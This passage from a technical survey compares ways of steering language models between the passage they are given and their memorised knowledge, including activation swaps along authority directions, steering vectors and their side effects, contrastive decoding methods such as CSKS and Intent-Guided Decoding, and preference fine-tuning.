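$$\text{GapClosure} = \frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}.$$

This equals 1 minus the ratio of the new gap to the old one. The table shows the measure's value for several invented outcomes when the original rates are 0.9 and 0.1.

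| High-authority prompts after the swap | Low-authority prompts after the swap | Calculation | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | (0 + 0) / 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.25 + 0.30) / 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | (0 + 0.55) / 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | (0.40 + 0.40) / 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | (0.80 + 0.80) / 0.8 | 200% |

At 100% gap closure, the two kinds of prompt get the same rate of context answers. At 200%, each kind has the other's original rate, which is what should happen if the coordinates carry the whole effect of authority. A gap closure of 69% therefore means the average swap carried about a third of the effect, not two thirds. A swap that works in only one direction can also produce this figure, as in the third row.

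Shih and colleagues say their swaps reproduce 30% to 68% of the shift that authority causes. Their *mediation index*, which is half the gap closure, is easier to interpret as a share of the full effect. The table gives both measures for the colour questions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closure | 68% | 56% | 30% |
| 95% interval | 61–75% | 48–64% | 25–37% |
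| Half the gap closure | 34% | 28% | 15% |

Natural differences in authority along these directions therefore affect the answer in all three models, but most of the effect must occur by other means. Swapping at a single layer did less than swapping at eight, so the result supports a series of directions spread over the middle and later layers rather than a single switch at one layer. The edited run is also partly artificial, because each inserted number comes from an ordinary run but the model would not normally combine it with the rest of the other prompt's activation.

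### Matched control directions

Random directions closed almost none of the gap, but they are a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two matched prompts usually differ very little along a random direction, so swapping that coordinate hardly changes the activation.

Shih and colleagues therefore built controls from directions along which activations vary more. A *covariance-matched* control is the difference between two real activations, with any part along the authority direction removed. A *matched-spectrum* control is a random mixture of the main directions of variation, weighted toward those along which activations vary most, again with the authority part removed. If either control closed as much of the gap as the authority direction did, there would be little reason to think that authority was responsible.

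In Llama and OLMo, the authority directions had 2.9 and 2.2 times the effect of the best covariance-matched control. In Qwen, the margin is clear, but the ratio is 18 in the main table and about 7 when calculated from the appendix, which gives a mediation index of 0.35 for authority and a maximum of 0.049 for the covariance-matched controls.

The matched-spectrum controls are harder to beat. In Qwen, the authority directions had 7.0 times the effect of the best such control, but the ratio was only 1.2 in Llama, and the difference in OLMo was marginal. If the ratio for Llama also refers to the best control, that control closed about 47% of the gap without using the authority direction. The evidence that these directions matter because they represent authority is therefore good for Qwen and weak for the other two models.

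### Adding more dimensions

Since one direction per layer carries only about a third of the effect in Qwen, the rest of the effect might lie along a few other directions. Shih and colleagues tested this on 24 colour facts not used to estimate any directions. They kept the original direction and added up to three more, taken from differences between high- and low-authority prompts with false claims. The mediation index rose from 0.326 with one dimension to 0.691 with two, 0.755 with three and 0.836 with four. Gap closure rose from 65% with one dimension to 167% with four.

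The figure for one dimension shows that the original direction works almost as well on new colour facts. The figures for the added dimensions are less informative. When the researchers shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the directions, the shuffled-label version did at least as well as the real one in all 99 attempts with two dimensions, and in 66 of 99 with four. In another control, they kept the original direction and randomly mixed the added ones. The real two-dimensional version scored below the 95th percentile of those results.

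One likely reason the larger swaps are more effective is that the added directions come from prompts on which the model gives different answers. Swapping along them could carry over part of the answer itself, or something else that affects the output, even if it is unrelated to authority. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the model represents authority in two or four dimensions.

### From colours to materials

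Shih and colleagues then wrote questions about what objects are made of. The prompts have the same structure as those in the first task, but none of the twelve possible materials is one of that task's colour names. They estimated a new set of directions from 48 objects and tested them on 84 others. Qwen2.5-7B recalled the right material in 98.8% of cases, and raising the authority of a false claim made the model answer from context more often, by 56 percentage points.

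The table shows the gap closure for each combination of directions and questions. The exchanged values always came from the questions under test, so only the direction changed.

| Questions | Directions from colour prompts | Directions from material prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 8.5% | 57.4% |

On the material questions, the colour directions closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for the directions from material prompts. The best control closed 4%, so very little of the effect transferred. The material directions did somewhat better on the colour questions, beating the best control by about 20 points.

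The colour directions had an advantage in this comparison because the test reused the facts the researchers had used to estimate them. But the 65% on new colour facts suggests that this advantage was small. It can't account for the drop from 74% to 21%, or for the difference on materials, where the test objects were new.

### Moving the values instead of the direction

A swap sets an activation's coordinate along a direction to a chosen value. Shih and colleagues next kept the material directions but took the values from colour prompts. They measured each colour prompt's coordinate along the colour direction, rescaled it to the range of the material coordinates and set the material prompt's coordinate to the result. This closed 68% of the gap, compared with 8% in a control that broke the link between the values and authority.

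The average probability of the context answer fell from 0.60 to 0.35 for high-authority prompts and rose from 0.03 to 0.17 for low-authority prompts. Both changes were in the intended direction, but neither type of prompt reached the other's original average.

The values carried little detail. Replacing the values from individual colour prompts with two averages per layer, one for high authority and one for low, closed 70% of the gap. Averages from material prompts closed 77%. Apparently each value only has to be on the high or low side, much like the two constants that Minder and colleagues set. This makes the transfer of values less surprising, because the material directions still supply everything specific to the material questions. Steering a new task would still require estimating directions for it.

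Rescaling the values didn't help either. Unscaled colour values closed 76% of the gap, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance. Rescaling made the model 10.6 points less likely to give the context answer on high-authority prompts, as intended, but also 14.8 points less likely to give it on low-authority prompts, where it was meant to make that answer more likely. Gap closure combines the two changes and shows only a small loss. Shih and colleagues chose these comparisons from a much larger set after they knew the main result, so the comparisons are best treated as exploratory.

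### Authority that the model represents but barely uses

Shih and colleagues also tried to transfer directions between facts about states and facts about countries. A direction from one set separated high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along it at any single layer had almost no effect on the answers. The largest effect at any of Qwen's 28 layers was 0.014 from states to countries and 0.038 from countries to states, whereas authority itself changed the rate of context answers by 0.454 and 0.492.

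This result is weaker than the one for materials because the swaps were made at only one layer at a time. Single-layer swaps also had less effect on the colour questions. Swapping at eight layers might have produced a larger effect here, so the null result does not rule out that the direction has an influence.

A change to the prompt gives better evidence that representing authority is different from using it. Shih and colleagues added redundant statements that each place is itself and that the model should output each candidate answer unchanged. These additions didn't change the facts or the possible answers, but they reduced the effect of authority from 0.454 to 0.120 on countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 on states, while 90% to 92% of the authority signal remained in the activations. The activations still differed between a confident claim and a rumour, but the model's answers depended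 much less on that difference. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. The experiment didn't edit the activations, so the result can't come from pushing them into an unusual state.

Directions that predict well across tasks and directions that change the output may come from different parts of a model. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found this for simple concepts such as "antonym". They chose one set of attention heads by how much each head changed the answer, and another by how consistently each head represented the concept across English prompts, prompts in another language and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the top five heads in the two sets did not overlap.

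The heads with the larger effect also carried information about the format of the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues used them to steer Llama-3.1-70B towards the antonym of "salty". A vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by 35 to 54 points. But these vectors had smaller effects on average, and did little unless the prompt already contained examples of antonyms.

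The colour directions may have a similar weakness. They are averaged over prompts that are all about colours, so they could combine authority with whatever prepares the model to name a colour. That would explain why they work on new colour facts but fail on materials. A direction that only detects authority could transfer almost perfectly as a detector and still have little effect on the answer. These are guesses, because Opiełka and colleagues did not study conflicts between context and memory.

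### Comparison with the learned direction

Minder and colleagues vary an instruction to follow or ignore the context, while Shih and colleagues vary how authoritative the prompt makes a claim appear. Their results therefore need not conflict, even though the direction Minder and colleagues learned also worked on other datasets and on related versions of the same model. A model can represent a claim as authoritative and still follow an instruction to ignore it. Authority could be one of several influences on a later choice between context and memory, which the learned direction controls more directly.

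The two studies also edited the model differently. Minder and colleagues set a trained direction in one layer to tuned constants. Shih and colleagues inserted only values from ordinary runs, which limits how far each edit can move the activation. The colour directions might work better on materials if they were set to larger, tuned values, but that would no longer test whether the unedited model uses them.

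The breadth of the training data may also matter. Minder and colleagues learned their direction from facts with 23 types of relation, so it was unlikely to be specific to colours or capitals. Shih and colleagues estimated theirs from 36 colour facts or 48 objects. An authority direction estimated from many types of question could be tested on a type left out, which would show whether the narrow data causes the poor transfer.

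The weak transfer of authority directions therefore doesn't refute the broad transfer of the learned direction, and the learned direction's success doesn't show that models use one direction for every influence on the choice between context and memory. The two groups' results are also hard to compare because one reports pair accuracy and the other reports gap closure.

Both studies edit Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and layer 16 is within the range that Shih and colleagues cover. Someone could therefore give that model the same false claims, varying their authority (high or low) and the instruction (follow or ignore the context). Measuring the angle between the two directions would help, but swapping values along the learned direction would be more informative. If the swap removed the effects of both authority and the instruction, both would probably act through that direction. If it removed only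 the effect of the instruction, authority must affect the answer some other way.

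## Side effects, and comparison with prompting, decoding and fine-tuning

An edit that switches a model between context and memory can also make it worse at other things. Studies of this switch check for such damage mainly with questions on which the passage and the model's memory agree, and on these KPI did much less damage than SpARE. Research that steers models towards something else, such as a topic or a personality trait, measures side effects in more detail. On the broadest benchmark in that research, a plain instruction in the prompt works better than a steering vector. For the choice between context and memory, the results of prompting and steering are closer, and decoding methods and fine-tuning are also strong alternatives.

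### Attention moved away from the relevant text

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace part of the damage from steering to the attention heads. For each new token, a head computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every earlier token. The score for token $j$ is $q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the length of these vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Luo and colleagues study edits that add a vector $r$ to the query, which changes each score by

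$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the steering strength. If $\delta_j$ were the same for every token, the shares would not change. It usually differs, so attention moves.

For example, let $q = (1, 0)$, and let the keys be $(2, 0)$ for a price token and $(0, 1)$ for a filler word. Without the $\sqrt{d'}$, the scores are 2 and 0, and the price token gets 88% of the attention. Adding $r = (0, 3)$ to the query changes the scores to 2 and 3, and the price token's share falls to 27%.

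Attention normally concentrates on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest, and more so at higher strengths. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking answers and gave it a maths problem, it incorrectly answered that the problem did not state the cost of a pizza.

Removing every part of $r$ that changes attention also removes most of the steering effect. The proposed method, SKOP, removes only the parts that move attention between the important tokens and the others, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. In the example, the two keys differ by $(2, -1)$. Without its component along that difference, $r$ becomes $(1.2, 2.4)$, which adds 2.4 to both scores and leaves the price with 88% of the attention. In a longer prompt, the edited vector could still shift attention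 between important tokens, which may be how it continues to steer.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is a judge's rating, from 1 to 4, of how corrigible (willing to accept correction) the answers are. Corrigibility is one of the behaviours used as steering targets. The other columns are scores on tests of instruction following, science, common sense and maths, averaged over all the steering targets.

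| Method | Corrigibility | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Averaged vector, residual stream | 2.79 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Averaged vector, queries | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 2.68 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 29.0 |

These losses are probably close to the worst case, because the researchers chose the edit strengths that steered best and reused them on the other tests. Someone who also cared about performance on those tests would choose a weaker edit. The explanation applies less directly to the methods in earlier sections. A vector added to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs, so lost attention may be only part of the problem. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

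Their test on long prompts is the most relevant to source choice. The model has to retrieve facts hidden in a long text while a vector steers it to put its answer in quotation marks. With 1,000 tokens, the query vector did almost no harm. With 16,000, retrieval fell from 97.8% without an edit to 72.6% with the vector and 88.2% with SKOP. A user's document can be much longer than a passage in NQ-Swap, and an edit meant to make a model follow a document would defeat its purpose if it made the model overlook parts of it.

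### Vectors that pick up a topic

An averaged vector includes whatever differed between its two sets of examples. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of deliberately adding an irrelevant difference. They built vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from examples with about 90% drawn from one cluster of related topics. With the skewed examples, the steering score of an ordinary averaged vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the vector's direction became close to the topic's direction (cosine similarity 0.849).

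Their remedy uses examples of many other concepts to identify what is irrelevant. For each concept $c$, a matrix $S_c$ records how far its activations spread from a common centre in each direction. For the target concept $t$, they compute

$$A_t = S_t - r\,\overline{S}_{\text{others}},$$

where $\overline{S}_{\text{others}}$ is the average matrix for the other concepts and $r$ is now a number that sets how heavily to count them. The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are directions along which the target's activations spread widely and the others' do not. Keeping only the part of the averaged vector that lies along these directions gave a score of 0.543 with the skewed examples, a loss of 12% from the same method's score with balanced ones.

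ContextFocus may have a similar problem. Its positive prompts contain a passage and its negative prompts do not, so the vector could partly represent prompt length. The projection might help if the other classes included prompts with long but irrelevant passages. This is untested, because Xenos and colleagues steer towards topics, truthfulness, emotions and personality traits.

### Edits that last through a conversation

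A model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Editing the residual stream at one token changes the keys and values that higher layers store for it, and every later token can attend to them. In a long conversation with an edit at every token, the effects of earlier edits can therefore add to the effect of the current one.

Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the requested topic. With an ordinary averaged vector, the share fell from 36% in the first turn to 10% in the last, because the model got stuck repeating itself. With a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation), it fell from 91% to 71%, and with their own vector, from 93% to 80%.

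They link the decline of the other vectors to the persistent cache, but the generated text could also be responsible. A repetitive reply becomes part of the next turn's prompt, so the model might continue the pattern even with a clean cache. Recomputing the cache without the edit before each turn would separate the two effects.

This matters when a user asks for the main argument of a newspaper article and then for criticisms of it. Reversing the edit between the two questions would not remove what the first edit left in the cache. Most source-choice experiments use a single question, so they can't detect this leftover effect.

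Shorter edits may reduce the problem. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) covers four models and five tasks, and finds that steering briefly, sometimes at a single token, often preserves more general ability for a similar amount of control. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes changing the cached keys and values once, after the model has processed the prompt, to keep the effect from building up. The right strength may also differ between tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that an instruction changes activations strongly at some tokens and weakly at others, and trains a small probe to set the steering strength accordingly.

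SpARE and the vector from Lou and colleagues edit activations only at the last prompt token, so they should alter less of the cache than ContextFocus, which edits them at every generated token.

### How vectors compare with prompts

The largest comparison of steering methods is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. The model has to carry out an ordinary instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept ($c$), its relevance to the instruction ($i$) and its fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

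$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. A vector strong enough to force the concept into the answer therefore scores 0 if the answer is ruined. The table shows average scores for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B over 500 concepts.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 |
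| LoReFT, which trains an edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single trained direction | 0.543 |
| Averaged vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Raising the steering strength always made the replies less relevant to the instruction. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept, and the average score dropped slightly, to 0.157. That fits the findings on SpARE's ranking of features.

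*Steering LLMs?* responds that AxBench underrates SAEs because its feature labels are poor. It matches features with Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball", keeps the features that pass Arad and colleagues' test of output effects, and tunes the steering strength for each one. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA but still fell short of prompting. However, the method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it avoids AxBench's task of finding a feature for whatever concept a user requests.

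In Xenos and colleagues' tests on three models of eight or nine billion parameters, prompts scored higher than their steering vector on AxBench (0.97 to 1.05, against 0.78 to 0.86), but the vector did better on truthfulness, personality and emotion. This may be because it is easier to tell a model to mention a bridge than to tell it to be truthful.

Models don't reliably comply when told to use only the passage. In *Task Matters*, conflicts between the passage and the model's memory lowered accuracy on tasks that require contextual knowledge. This happened even in GPT-5.2, where an implausible contradiction lowered accuracy by about 31 points. Minder and colleagues' direction controlled the ordinary instruct model better than a short instruction did, and on Mistral, ContextFocus and a reworded prompt performed about equally well. The AxBench ranking therefore may not hold for choosing between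 context and memory, although a good prompt is still the baseline that any edit has to beat.

### Context-aware decoding

Decoding methods change the model's next-token scores and leave its activations alone. Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi and colleagues, runs the model with and without the passage for each token. It multiplies the scores with the passage by $1 + a$ and subtracts $a$ times the scores without it, which is the formula given earlier with $a$ in place of $\beta$. A positive $a$ amplifies the difference the passage made, and a negative $a$ reduces it. The table gives an invented example in which the passage says that the capital of France is London.

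| Scores used | London | Paris | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Without the passage | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2% |
| Combined, $a = 0.5$ | 3.0 | 1.75 | 78% |
| Combined, $a = -0.8$ | 0.4 | 3.7 | 4% |

Even with the passage, the model ranks "Paris" above "London", but the passage has raised the score of "London" by 2 and lowered that of "Paris" by 1.5. Setting $a = 0.5$ adds half of that change again, which is enough to reverse the order.

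The method requires a second forward pass for every token. The second prompt omits the passage, so the total compute is less than double when the passage is long. The method does not require access to activations, but it needs the model's token scores, which a service that returns only text does not provide.

The rule works poorly if the passage hardly affects the model. Suppose the scores with the passage were 1 for "London" and 4 for "Paris". With $a = 0.5$ they would become 1.5 and 4, and "London" would win only if $a$ were above 3. Such a high value could turn a correct answer into a false one, because a passage that supports "Paris" could produce the same scores by making the model slightly less sure of an answer it already knew.

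COIECD, described in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), is meant to avoid this. It uses an entropy test to sort tokens into conflicting and non-conflicting ones, then strengthens the passage's influence on the conflicting tokens and relies more on memory for the rest.

### Continuous control from two small models

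The contrast can also come from outside the model. In CSKS, developed by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, two small models do the steering. The researchers fine-tune one to answer from context and the other to answer from memory, with 7,568 examples each. They then add the difference between the small models' scores to those of the large model:

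$$\text{score}(y) = D_{\text{large}}(y) + \alpha\left[D_{\text{context}}(y) - D_{\text{memory}}(y)\right].$$

The large models were Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the small models were their 8B and 7B versions. Each question had the context answer and the memory answer as options. The table shows how often the models chose the context answer, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives harder questions more weight.

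| Method | Llama, MuSiQue | Llama, PopQA | Qwen, MuSiQue | Qwen, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.1 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Prompt | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| COIECD | 38.4 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| CSKS | 66.7 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

Context-aware decoding outperformed the prompt on Qwen but did not help on Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to large models' own contrast between runs with and without the context, which is too weak to overcome what they learned in training. CSKS has an advantage because it is the only method in the table trained to prefer one source. Fine-tuning the large model on the same examples would be a closer comparison.

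Results also varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. On MuSiQue, unmodified Llama chose the context answer 64.9% of the time when it was the same kind of thing as the memory answer, but only 20.2% when it was a different kind. CSKS raised the first figure by 13 points and the second by 40. On PopQA, when the two answers were the same kind of thing, the prompt did better than CSKS, with 73.0% against 69.8%.

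Negative values of $\alpha$ steer towards memory. Setting $\alpha = -2$ lowered the score by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 points for Qwen, compared with no steering. Intermediate values had intermediate effects, so changing $\alpha$ adjusts the strength of steering gradually. Minder and colleagues used two fixed settings, so they did not show this for their direction.

Wang and colleagues used eight MMLU subjects to test how steering affects accuracy on questions without a passage. Qwen's accuracy was 86.5% without steering, 83.1% at $\alpha = +2$ and 85.0% at $\alpha = -2$. The larger loss at $\alpha = +2$ makes sense, since this setting steers the model away from memory, its only source for these questions.

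Running two 7B models beside a 72B one adds about a fifth to the computation, judging by parameter counts, and 3B models steered Qwen about as well. The method doesn't need the large model's weights. Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose interface returned scores for only the five most likely tokens, and raised the model's MuSiQue score from 51.2 to 93.5. The method could not have produced an answer from the context if the answer's first token was not among those five.

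### Letting the user's instruction set the direction

With CSKS, someone still has to choose $\alpha$. Intent-Guided Decoding, by Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, takes the direction from the prompt. In strict mode, the user asks the model to answer from the passage. In truth mode, the user warns that the passage may be misleading and asks for the correct answer. The method compares the probabilities from the user's own prompt with those from a prompt that says to follow the passage and from prompts that leave the passage out:

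$$p_{\text{final}}(y) \propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{context}}(y)}{p_{\text{memory}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the user's prompt gives "London" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.4. The context prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory prompts give them 0.1 and 0.9. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the ratio divides London's 0.6 by 3 and multiplies Paris's 0.4 by 3, so "Paris" gets 86%. With $\lambda = +0.5$, "London" gets 93%.

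The method recalculates $\lambda$ for every token. $\lambda$ is zero when the context and memory prompts lead to similar predictions. Otherwise, its sign depends on the user's mode and on which source gives the more confident prediction. Its size depends on how reliable that source seems, for example whether three differently worded memory prompts produce the same answer. Before generation starts, a separate filter can replace the whole answer with the memory answer if the memory prompts favour it by at least a factor of three and the user's prompt does not favour the context answer.

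The table shows the percentage of correct answers in truth mode. The passages in NQ-Swap support a false answer, and those in KILT-NQ support the correct one.

| Model and questions | No passage | Passage, ordinary decoding | Passage, Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 68.5 | 49.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, KILT-NQ | 37.8 | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NQ-Swap | 91.5 | 42.0 | 77.0 |
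| Qwen2.5-14B, KILT-NQ | 37.2 | 74.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, NQ-Swap | 70.0 | 27.0 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, KILT-NQ | 35.4 | 74.8 | 72.2 |

The warning in the prompt was not enough. Qwen2.5-14B had memorized the answers to 91.5% of the NQ-Swap questions, but with the false passage in its prompt it answered only 42.0% of them correctly. The decoding rule recovered much of the difference and lowered accuracy on KILT-NQ by a few points. Deleting the passage worked better than the decoding rule for two of the three models on NQ-Swap, but it roughly halved accuracy on KILT-NQ. The decoding rule is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know whether their passage is accurate.

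In strict mode, it raised the share of answers that followed the context on NQ-Swap from 50.0% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.0% to 81.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. Across all five models and three datasets with supporting passages, changes in accuracy ranged from −3.4 to +1.8 points.

These tests don't include true passages that correct a wrong answer the model gives with high confidence. Because the rule relies on confidence, it would probably reject a genuine press release about a new museum director as readily as a forged one. It also takes a lot of computation, because each token needs predictions from five prompts. Jin and colleagues compared it with methods based on reasoning about which source to trust, but not with SHIFT or any other edit to the activations.

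### Training the preference into the weights

Fine-tuning makes the change permanent. ContextDPO uses direct preference optimisation, a training method that takes pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, the preferred answer $y^+$ follows the passage and the rejected answer $y^-$ comes from memory. The loss is

$$L = -\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

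where $x$ is the prompt with the passage, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss falls as the two models diverge.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of "London" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.6 to 0.3, the bracket becomes $\log 2 + \log 2 \approx 1.39$, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22. The loss doesn't depend on which answer is true, so the model learns to prefer the passage even when the passage is false. Reversing that preference would require training a second model on reversed pairs.

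Every ConFiQA question comes with a passage, so ContextDPO's strong results there don't show how the training affected answers from memory alone. Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can do considerable harm. LoRA reduced Llama's maths score from 75.2 to 29.0 in Luo and colleagues' tests, and full fine-tuning lowered MMLU accuracy in the SHIFT study. Neither study trained a model specifically to follow false passages, so the size of the effect may be different for ContextDPO.

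ParamMute, a method from 2025, suppresses feed-forward layers associated with unfaithful answers and also trains the model to rely on the supplied text. SHIFT's gates also act on feed-forward layers, without changing the original weights.

### The approaches side by side

The last two columns of the table cover two side effects. The first column shows how often an edit changed an answer that already came from the requested source, which Zhao and colleagues measured on NQ-Swap for every approach except fine-tuning. The second shows the effect on questions without a passage. A dagger marks a cell for which none of these studies compares the approach with another row on the same model and questions. The run-time entries describe what each method has to compute, not measured times.

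| Approach | Access needed | Data needed | Extra run-time cost | Control in both directions | Unwanted changes on NQ-Swap | Questions without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | None, or a few demonstrations | A longer prompt | Yes, but often incomplete | About as few as SpARE | Unknown† |
| Decoding | Token scores | None, or 7,568 examples per small model for CSKS | One extra run per token, four for Intent-Guided Decoding, or two small models for CSKS | Yes | Few towards context, many towards memory | CSKS cost Qwen2.5-72B up to 3.4 points on MMLU† |
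| Dense vector | Activations | 1,501 questions for ContextFocus | One vector addition per edited token | Yes | More than SpARE | Lou and colleagues' memory vector kept 80.8% to 98.0% of known answers† |
| SAE edit | Activations and a trained SAE | At least 128 examples for SpARE, plus the SAE's own training text | SAE calculations in a few layers for SpARE, vector additions for KPI | Yes for SpARE; KPI tested only towards context | About as few as demonstrations | Unknown† |
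| Fine-tuning | Weights | 2,048 examples for Minder and colleagues | None once trained | Yes if trained on both instructions; ContextDPO only towards context | Unknown† | Full fine-tuning cost Qwen3-1.7B 5.1 points on MMLU† |
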